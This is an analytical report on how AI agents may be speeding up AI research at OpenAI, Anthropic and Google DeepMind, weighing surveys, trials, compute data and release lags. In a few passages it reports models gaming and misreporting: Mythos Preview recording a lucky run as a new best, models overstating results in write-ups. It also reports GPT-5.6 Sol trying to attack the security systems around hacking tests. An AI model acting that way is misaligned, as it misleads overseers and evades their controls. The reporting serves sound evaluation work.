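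Replacement time is a better measure than lines of code because a long-winded change need not count for more than a concise one. But it can still overstate the value of the work. An engineer with an agent may add a feature that nobody would have spent three days building without one, and the estimate will include all three days. Codex is also a product, so faster work on it does not directly make the next model more capable.

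Most of the compute that OpenAI uses for research goes into work that customers never see. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, 90% of it went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Some of the experiments tested ideas that failed, and others produced results that enter a later model.

This split also limits what a developer gains by moving compute into final training. If OpenAI had 90 units for experiments and 10 for final runs, it could double the compute for final runs by giving up a ninth of its experiment compute. If it kept doing this, it would soon run short of new methods to use in those runs. The estimate is for a year in which agents did little research, and the best split may have changed since. Compute for experiments becomes more valuable if agents can design far more of them than before, but the developer may need less of it if agents get better at predicting which ideas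 will work.

### Infrastructure, troubleshooting and checking

OpenAI used Epoch AI's classification of AI research to sort its agents' output by kind of work. The classification divides research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI measured each kind of work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

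In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. Token counts probably understate the importance of planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while a week of log files can fill thousands of pages. But the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

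Troubleshooting offers some of the clearest evidence that agents save people time. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time on other improvements to its systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels. As far as OpenAI knows, they did not take their questions to another channel staffed by people.

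Such help can speed up research without changing what researchers discover. Suppose a hardware fault stops an experiment on a Friday evening. An agent that restarts it immediately lets it run over the weekend, so the researchers have their result on Monday instead of Wednesday. If the idea was poor, they learn this two days sooner and can use the time to try another. The new idea may help the model, but rejecting a poor idea two days sooner does not in itself raise a benchmark score.

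Agents also create work for the people who check what they produce. OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. The company's mathematical work gives an idea of how much checking a large batch of results can require. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Further corrections followed later in the month. The Rundown AI expects AI developers may likewise have to spend more time on replication and review as their agents propose more improvements.

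AI researchers often have to use compute to find out whether a proposed training method works, so a large supply of plausible proposals can take up chips as well as staff time. Mathematicians, by contrast, can settle whether a proof is right by reading it or having a computer check it.

### How safety restrictions redirected research

When OpenAI restored its training service after the July 2026 shutdown, it imposed much tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted their work. During the two-week pause, some experiments continued on Astra-class models, then OpenAI's most advanced. More than half of the compute for these experiments, measured by chips allocated, went to runs intended mainly to test the new safety and security measures.

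Those runs would have looked like ordinary research in a simple count. They used the newest model and many chips, and required skilled staff. But they were meant to make later training safer, so outsiders had no reason to expect higher scores from them.

A second restriction followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra's cyber capabilities might be at the critical level in the company's safety framework. Staff could then run the model only in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

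These percentages also imply roughly how OpenAI had divided its chips. The 17.2% rise in other work replaced 85% of the chip use lost when Astra work fell by 59.2%, so the other work must originally have been nearly three times as large as the Astra work. Of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, about 25 were used for Astra before the second restriction and 75 for other models. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra and 87 or 88 for the others, so total use had fallen by only about 2%.

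Someone who saw only the total would have noticed almost no change, even though work on the most advanced model had lost more than half of its compute. OpenAI interprets the change as substitution, and its researchers told colleagues that they had found other uses for the chips. Evidence from a single week cannot rule out other causes, but the timing and size of the two changes make substitution the natural explanation.

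How much progress OpenAI lost to the restrictions depends on how it then used the chips. If it had been giving compute to the most useful projects first, the replacement projects were probably less useful than the Astra work they displaced. They may still have contributed to later models, since researchers can sometimes apply a method developed on a smaller model to a larger one. OpenAI also still had its results from before the restrictions. The episode therefore probably delayed some gains in capability and reduced others, but the size of these effects cannot be determined from how the chips were allocated.

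OpenAI concludes from the episode that a rule that slows work on one model may slow a developer's research as a whole by much less. When a developer restricts one use of compute, the chips remain valuable and researchers will look for another use for them.

### When old research appears in new models

OpenAI's November report includes three research outputs: lines of code, experiments, and the OpenAI ECI, the company's own series of scores on the capability index. Only the OpenAI ECI measures how good the models are, so it is the most directly relevant to research acceleration. But METR (2026), in a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research, describes capability trends as intrinsically lagging, because a gain can be observed only once a model has it. The index therefore cannot reflect an idea that has not yet been used in a training run.

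Public scores have the same weakness, and the release lag adds to it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Cunningham and colleagues found a relation in public data that makes a four-point gain equivalent to about 1.8 times as much training compute. OpenAI could have achieved this gain with more chips, better methods or both, and the scores don't show when it did the underlying research.

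That research can be quite old. The Decoder reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of a two-year research effort. A sudden rise in capability from such a model in 2026 could come from ideas that people worked out in 2024 and 2025, when agents contributed much less.

On 24 November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The analysis showed a jump in progress from around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the default explanation should be a backlog of ordinary human research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, applied the methods it had accumulated and used chips that it previously couldn't.

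The timing is plausible. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud, the model from around March, from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. A very large training run takes three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI would have had time for another one. gw does not claim to have established this history, and part of it rests on guesses about which model appears where in OpenAI's chart.

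OpenAI's interviews fit this account better for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6.2 Astra. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. If they are right, AI had by then begun to contribute to the ideas as well as to the code for testing them. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. The interviews do not show how much of the model's improvement came from the pretraining insights. METR warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes and that the contributions are hard to weigh against human effort.

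Public scores are a further reason not to attribute every acceleration to agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's best public scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced, and followed a roughly straight line afterwards. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that change. If OpenAI's heavy use of agents in the summer and autumn of 2026 leads to a second acceleration, it may not appear in public scores until the company has trained and released further models.

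### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. It also found that AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

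This is the clearest case of a developer reporting extensive use of AI without a matching acceleration. The steady index matters most because, if Google DeepMind had been holding back much better models while its public scores rose slowly, an internal index that covered those models should have accelerated. The steady index suggests instead that other limits offset the help from AI, or that the help was small.

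The 88% figure is consistent with both possibilities. Approving a plan in one minute and spending two days rewriting the code both count as helping with a change. If most human contributions were brief, engineers could be working several times as fast as before. Applying Amdahl's law would require knowing what share of the total working time people still had to supply.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, went further in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

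The two accounts are partly compatible. Because of diminishing returns, a developer needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort while the index keeps rising at a steady rate. AI would then be a major cause of recent gains without having accelerated them, and its contribution would become visible only if the company stopped using it and progress slowed. Faster releases are also compatible with a steady rise in the index, because a company that releases twice as many models, each with half the improvement, makes the same progress in a year.

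Google DeepMind's work may also have changed between the two statements, although a month is a short time for a change of that size to reach finished models. The October finding comes from an assessment of whether AI research by AI poses a serious risk, where a lack of acceleration is reassuring, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success in the interview. The October account deserves more weight on the question of pace because only that account refers to a measured trend.

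### What developers choose to publish

OpenAI wrote that it published its data to inform public debate and encourage other companies to disclose similar data. It also supports a legal requirement to track progress towards recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the September report appeared at the same time as an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who warned that accelerating progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Figures that show rapid change support that case and also present OpenAI as a leader in the field. However, the company included less flattering results, such as the need for human intervention, and warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

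Developers also choose their own definitions. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would need to do them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% refers to tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate, and Google DeepMind's 88% refers to changes in code. So the three numbers cannot be used to rank the companies by how much of their research AI does.

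Naam considers OpenAI's disclosures the standard that other developers should meet, sees Google beginning to follow, and criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data. Anthropic has the strongest outside finding of acceleration, but it has published less about its daily research work than OpenAI, whose detailed records mostly cover activity.

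## Staff surveys and controlled experiments: how large the gains are

However, Anthropic has published its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. These rose from about twofold for the median respondent in early 2026 to about fourfold that spring, and staff informally gave a figure of about twelvefold in the autumn. If staff overrate the help they get, the real gain is smaller than they report, which would explain much of the mismatch between internal reports and public scores.

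### What Anthropic staff report

Anthropic surveyed 132 people in 2025 for its *Claude at Work Survey*. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models at the time. Respondents answered "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" by choosing a band, such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. They also rated how Claude changed the time they spent and the volume they produced on each task. These questions measure quantity, so a person who produced twice as many charts could truthfully report a large gain whether or not anyone needed the charts.

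The twofold figure comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Sixteen staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling) and a mean of 152%. Anthropic had reported the same median for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, from a similarly small group of heavy users.

In a survey on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff how their productivity compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. METR (2026) describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Very large answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average, but they still raise it. For example, answers of 1.5, 2, 3, 10 and 12 have a geometric mean of about 4, although three of the five are 3 or less.

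The twelvefold figure is the least documented. Cotra attributes it to informal self-reports from Anthropic staff about the company's internal models, but does not say what they were asked or how many answered. The three figures cannot be treated as a single series, because part of the rise from 2 to 4 to 12 may come from asking different people in different ways.

### Time saved, labour uplift and value

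People can also understand "how much faster" in several ways. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 of them coding her main experiments, twice as fast as she could without AI, and 16 thinking and in meetings, where AI doesn't help. In the last four, she gets an agent to build a dashboard for her results. Building it by hand would have taken 80 hours, and she wouldn't have built it, because eight more hours of her usual work would have helped the project as much as the dashboard did.

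| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the work she did | (40 + 16 + 80) / 40 | 3.4 |
| Labour uplift | (40 + 16 + 8) / 40 | 1.6 |
| Value of her output, if the extra 24 hours of work are worth half as much per hour as the first 40 | (40 + 12) / 40 | 1.3 |

The dashboard accounts for the whole difference between the first two rows. The third row is lower still because people tend to do their most useful work first, so working faster mainly adds less useful tasks. All three answers are honest, but only the second should be used in economic models that convert labour uplift into faster progress.

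METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the second question, because dividing work among several people usually loses some efficiency, but saw no clear difference. Respondents probably did not work out their answers very precisely.

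METR guesses that Anthropic's staff were thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, so their answers would correspond to the first row of the table. If that is right, and the ratio of speed gains to value gains is the same at Anthropic as in METR's sample, a reported fourfold gain would mean a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. This correction is rough because most of METR's respondents worked elsewhere and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

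Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of METR's earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Transcripts record what people did with AI, so studies that use them don't have to rely on people's memory. METR (2026) used a model to analyze 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do each piece of successful work without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time staff actually spent. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at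 once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Staff said they would not have made three and a half of eight sampled code changes without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done. When several staff estimated their own savings for the same work, every answer was below the model's central estimate, so an automated judge can overstate the gain too.

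### How the wording of a survey changes the result

In its 16-person survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked about productivity and also whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company relied mainly on the answers to this second question to argue that the model could not automate AI research. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey gave little support for that conclusion.

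The survey had only sixteen respondents, and its wording may have influenced them. The title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the opening said that the answers would help to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%.

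Five respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, but did not follow up with the eleven whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but it needed outside evidence, including its own tests, to reach that view.

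Most of these faults would make Claude look less capable than it was. Staff who overestimate their own productivity with AI would instead inflate the uplift figures. METR's review therefore does not prove that the twofold or fourfold figure is too high, although METR does doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work in either kind of survey.

Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, but it did not do so this time. The weaknesses staff reported included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work, and research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing). A model with these weaknesses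 could still save a researcher a great deal of time on well-defined tasks.

### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR doubts self-reports largely because of a trial in which it compared how fast people believed they worked with how long they took. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Random assignment keeps developers from saving AI for the easy tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it was.

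The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer, as restated in METR 2026), but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The median respondent to METR's 2026 survey also remembered a gain for March 2025, of 1.3 times. The survey covered different people doing different work, but it shows how readily people remember AI as having helped.

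It is unclear how to apply this error to Anthropic. A fourfold gain means that work takes 75% less time. If staff were wrong by the same 40 percentage points as the developers, the true saving would be 35%, or a gain of about 1.5 times. If they were wrong by the same proportion, the gain would be about 2.7 times. Either estimate could be far too low, because Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share.

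METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, many with newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and even the favourable end for returning developers, 38% less time, would make them only 1.6 times as fast.

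The estimate changed partly because the tools had improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up. But the follow-up is a poor guide to the size of the gain, because the people and tasks that stood to benefit most were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept this condition. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

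Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

Developers working with several agents also struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they often switched to another task while an agent worked. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, but considers the results only very weak evidence of how much larger. The 2025 trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, even though its measured slowdown is out of date.

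### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Another way to check a reported gain is to ask what else would be true if it were correct. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this for the Mythos Preview figure, which he interpreted as a labour uplift of 4. By his weights, that uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. If the figure were correct, he would have cut his median forecast for an AI that could take over coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

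Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. He roughly estimated the labour uplift at 1.55 and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. With the same weights, an uplift of 1.55 makes progress only about 1.18 times as fast, which would be hard to detect from a handful of model scores. He also objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. The company later gave more information in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which included an extended staff survey about Mythos, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

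The pace of progress that spring could not disprove a fourfold gain, because any help from Mythos Preview would appear only in later models. Anthropic's internal capability scores did rise faster in the period leading up to the model. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI available at the time. That is evidence that earlier models had contributed little, but it does not show how much Mythos Preview would contribute.

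The eightfold rise in code provides a second test. In Kwa's simplest model, it implies a labour uplift of about 2.8 if AI helps only with coding. For an uplift of 4, AI would also have to double the speed of all other work, including reading, planning, analysing results and talking to colleagues. Some of that is plausible, since agents now do parts of the analysis. A twelvefold gain is much harder to reach, because all the other work would have to go nine times as fast even if code output had doubled again by the autumn, to 16 times its old level.

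Anthropic's models had improved considerably by the autumn, so the gain then could have been larger than the spring figure. METR later found that progress had roughly doubled, and Cotra used this finding to infer a labour uplift of about ten. The finding also makes a large gain easier to believe, but Cotra's inference depends heavily on the weights in her model.

### Experiments on research itself

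Research staff may struggle to judge how much AI contributed to even a single result. In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, some staff said the model had independently made major research contributions. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only these claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

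Models can also produce activity that looks like research but adds no knowledge. In one case from Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview had finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. The model's notes recorded a chance result as a new best. These runs would have inflated a count of experiments, and a manager reading the notes might have credited the model with an improvement that did not exist.

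In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could make a research advance on their own. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

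Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving them two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate how a developer's output of completed code and reports could rise sharply without a similar rise in findings that its researchers trust.

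Some results are more favourable to AI. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem with five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them; Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner had no direct human comparison for this task, and it had chosen a problem with a known solution, so the model did not have to find a promising question. Even so, the increase from two to four between successive models suggests that conclusions about what AI cannot do in research may soon be outdated.

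All of these experiments tested agents working largely alone. The engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed could be very useful to a researcher who noticed early that a project was going wrong. Agents that do poorly unsupervised could therefore still provide a substantial labour uplift, but their poor results make it less likely that the uplift is as large for choosing problems and interpreting evidence as it is for engineering.

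### Applying the evidence to unreleased models

Random assignment gives the best evidence that AI caused a change in speed, but METR's trials covered programmers outside AI companies, using released tools. The follow-up's data were already months old when METR published it in February 2026, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview soon afterwards. An AI company could run a similar trial internally, although many staff would probably resist working without AI. Comparing a new model with the previous one would be easier to arrange, but it would measure only the latest improvement. The company would still need an estimate of how much the older model helped.

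A developer can use transcripts to study unreleased models without taking them away from anyone. This would give only an upper limit on the gain, and the limit would be far too high if staff spent much of their saved time on work they would otherwise have skipped. Developers could bring it closer to the actual gain by asking staff which pieces of work they would have done anyway, as METR did for its eight code changes.

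Surveys are so far the main public source of figures on how much unreleased models help the people using them. They are better suited to detecting changes in these gains than to measuring their size. If the same people answered the same question every few months and always overstated their gains by the same proportion, the error would cancel out when comparing dates. Anthropic's published figures do not meet these conditions. METR hopes to survey its own respondents again and to run a similar survey inside major AI companies.

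Experiments with released models set a lower bound on what a developer's best model can do in research, and that bound quickly becomes outdated. Outsiders also have few fair problems to test models on, because a model trained after a method becomes public may remember it, as happened in Epoch AI's test. A developer could test its strongest model on one of its many unpublished methods, provided it had kept every description of that method out of the model's training data.

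## Release histories: models used inside before, or instead of, public release

The gap between a developer's best model and the ones outsiders can test depends on how long the developer uses a model before releasing it. Companies rarely publish the date their staff first got a model, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and opened it to a small group of partner organisations.

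Anthropic relied on the model heavily in those six weeks. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post that quotes the company at length, includes its remark that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human interaction than with earlier models. Meanwhile, outsiders could read a risk report in which the most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Customers first got a model of its class when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff had one.

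The table gives the dates for these and other models. Companies or news outlets have documented all of them except those marked "inferred".

| Model | First internal use | First public announcement | Restricted access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 or later (inferred) | 14 March 2023 | – | 14 March 2023, for paying subscribers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; same class from 9 June 2026 |
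| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before 9 June 2026 (inferred) | 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5: 9 June 2026 | Fable 5: 9 June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Unknown | May 2026 | – | None by 10 August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Before 1 September 2026 (inferred) | 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1: 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1: 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Weeks before launch"; July or August 2026 (inferred) | 7 August 2026, as an upcoming model | 3 September 2026 | 4–5 September 2026 |
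| Gemini 4 Argon | August or September 2026 (inferred) | 30 September 2026 | – | 13 October 2026 |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Those seven months are an upper limit on the release lag, because OpenAI spent much of the time on the further training and safety tests that make a raw model usable.

The lag for GPT-6 Astra is less certain. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, puts the internal rollout "weeks before launch" and gives no date. OpenAI ran training experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July, but training a model is different from using it for everyday work. Staff may therefore have had Astra for between a couple of weeks and about six weeks before launch. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported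 that Business and Pro customers got it a day later, and Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*, reported that it reached the $20-a-month Plus plan on 5 September.

Only the public dates are documented for Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon", and announced its release to everyone in a second post 13 days later. Google had said by early August that it was training Gemini 4. If training was still under way then, staff can hardly have had a finished model more than about ten weeks before the public did.

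### Why developers hold models back

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public largely because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company first offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this restriction. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says OpenAI's decision to start with businesses echoes Anthropic's.

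Fear of misuse can delay a model's release for months, even if the danger turns out to be small. *Claude Mythos* counts only GPT-2 as a comparable earlier model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published it in full nine months later. OpenAI worried about the effects of machine-written text, but the model proved harmless.

Anthropic ended the restriction on Mythos-class models by releasing the next one in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. When a customer asks Fable 5 for help in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of sessions never trigger this switch. Mythos 5 went only to users who already had Mythos Preview.

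Outsiders could therefore test most, but not all, of the model's abilities in June. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. A customer who tried the same work with Fable 5 might have got an answer from the weaker model, and there is no fixed date by which skills like these will be released to the public.

Safety testing delayed GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI suspected, on 7 August, that the model's cyber capabilities were critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a model at this level as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and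 describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August and concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the critical threshold. By then it had evidence that the model was also better behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

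Only some of these delays widened the gap between what OpenAI had and what outsiders could see. Staff can keep using a model that customers lack while its release is postponed, but nobody has the better model if the training run itself is postponed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now also requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. More testing at this stage makes a developer's release lag look shorter, because the lag starts only once staff can use the model.

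Serving cost may also have influenced Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, although the company did not give it as the main reason. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Two months later, Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50, and OpenAI set the same prices for Astra, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Either the model had become much cheaper to run or Anthropic had charged its first customers more.

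OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. Plus subscribers had to wait about a week longer for it than those on the most expensive plan because, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the company was out of GPUs. OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers that July.

Safety monitoring now adds to the number of chips a release needs. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks, and it monitors customers' use of Astra with tools in a similar way. At that rate, a service that runs on 10,000 chips needs another 2,000 for monitoring, which can't be used for research.

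Rivals can use any answer a developer sells as training data. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic treats it as one of the high-risk areas where Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. This protects some of Anthropic's lead without delaying the release, and no model in the table is known to have been delayed only to prevent distillation.

Finally, a model can be worth more to a developer while nobody else has it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote on 5 September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months because productivity had risen so much, and would ship them at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, asks whether such an advantage grows faster than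 it spreads to others. If each unreleased model helps the developer build the next one before rivals match the current one, releasing a model does not close the gap.

Sottiaux's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds. He promotes a product that runs on Astra, and he gave no measurements. The six-month figure is also a forecast, since staff had used the model for only weeks and could not yet have saved that much time. Even if exclusive use gave OpenAI an advantage, that does not mean it delayed the release to keep it. The company gave safety as its reason, and it opened Astra to ordinary subscribers within two days of the launch.

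If the forecast is right, it is also evidence that the gain would not stay hidden for long. Customers would be using the new products half a year sooner than planned, even if no capability index recorded the change.

### Gains that never reach a flagship model

In May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference and promised to release it the next month. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. In the meantime, Google released three smaller Flash models. Its strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from at least five other developers on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

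Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritise coding. A spokesperson said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing. A stalled model is poor evidence of hidden progress, because it may not be good enough to release. But methods developed for it can still go into its successor. If Gemini 4 Argon inherited methods this way, several months of improvement reached the public at once. Google's public scores would then have stayed flat and jumped even though its research had advanced steadily, which would fit the steady internal index that Google DeepMind reported.

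A developer can also use its strongest model to train smaller ones and release only those. In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, which it had trained with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. It then postponed Behemoth's release, so outsiders could measure only the smaller models. The research gave them better models at a low price, but an index that tracks the highest score at any date does not reflect a lower price.

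Other gains go into software and hardware around the model. OpenAI's engineers used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing Codex in a test environment. Fixing it made each turn of a session start 25 times faster but raised peak memory use by about 30%. Codex with Astra has also written code for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed. On selected parts of a model, this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions. Faster code like this can also free chips for research, and so raise benchmark scores later.

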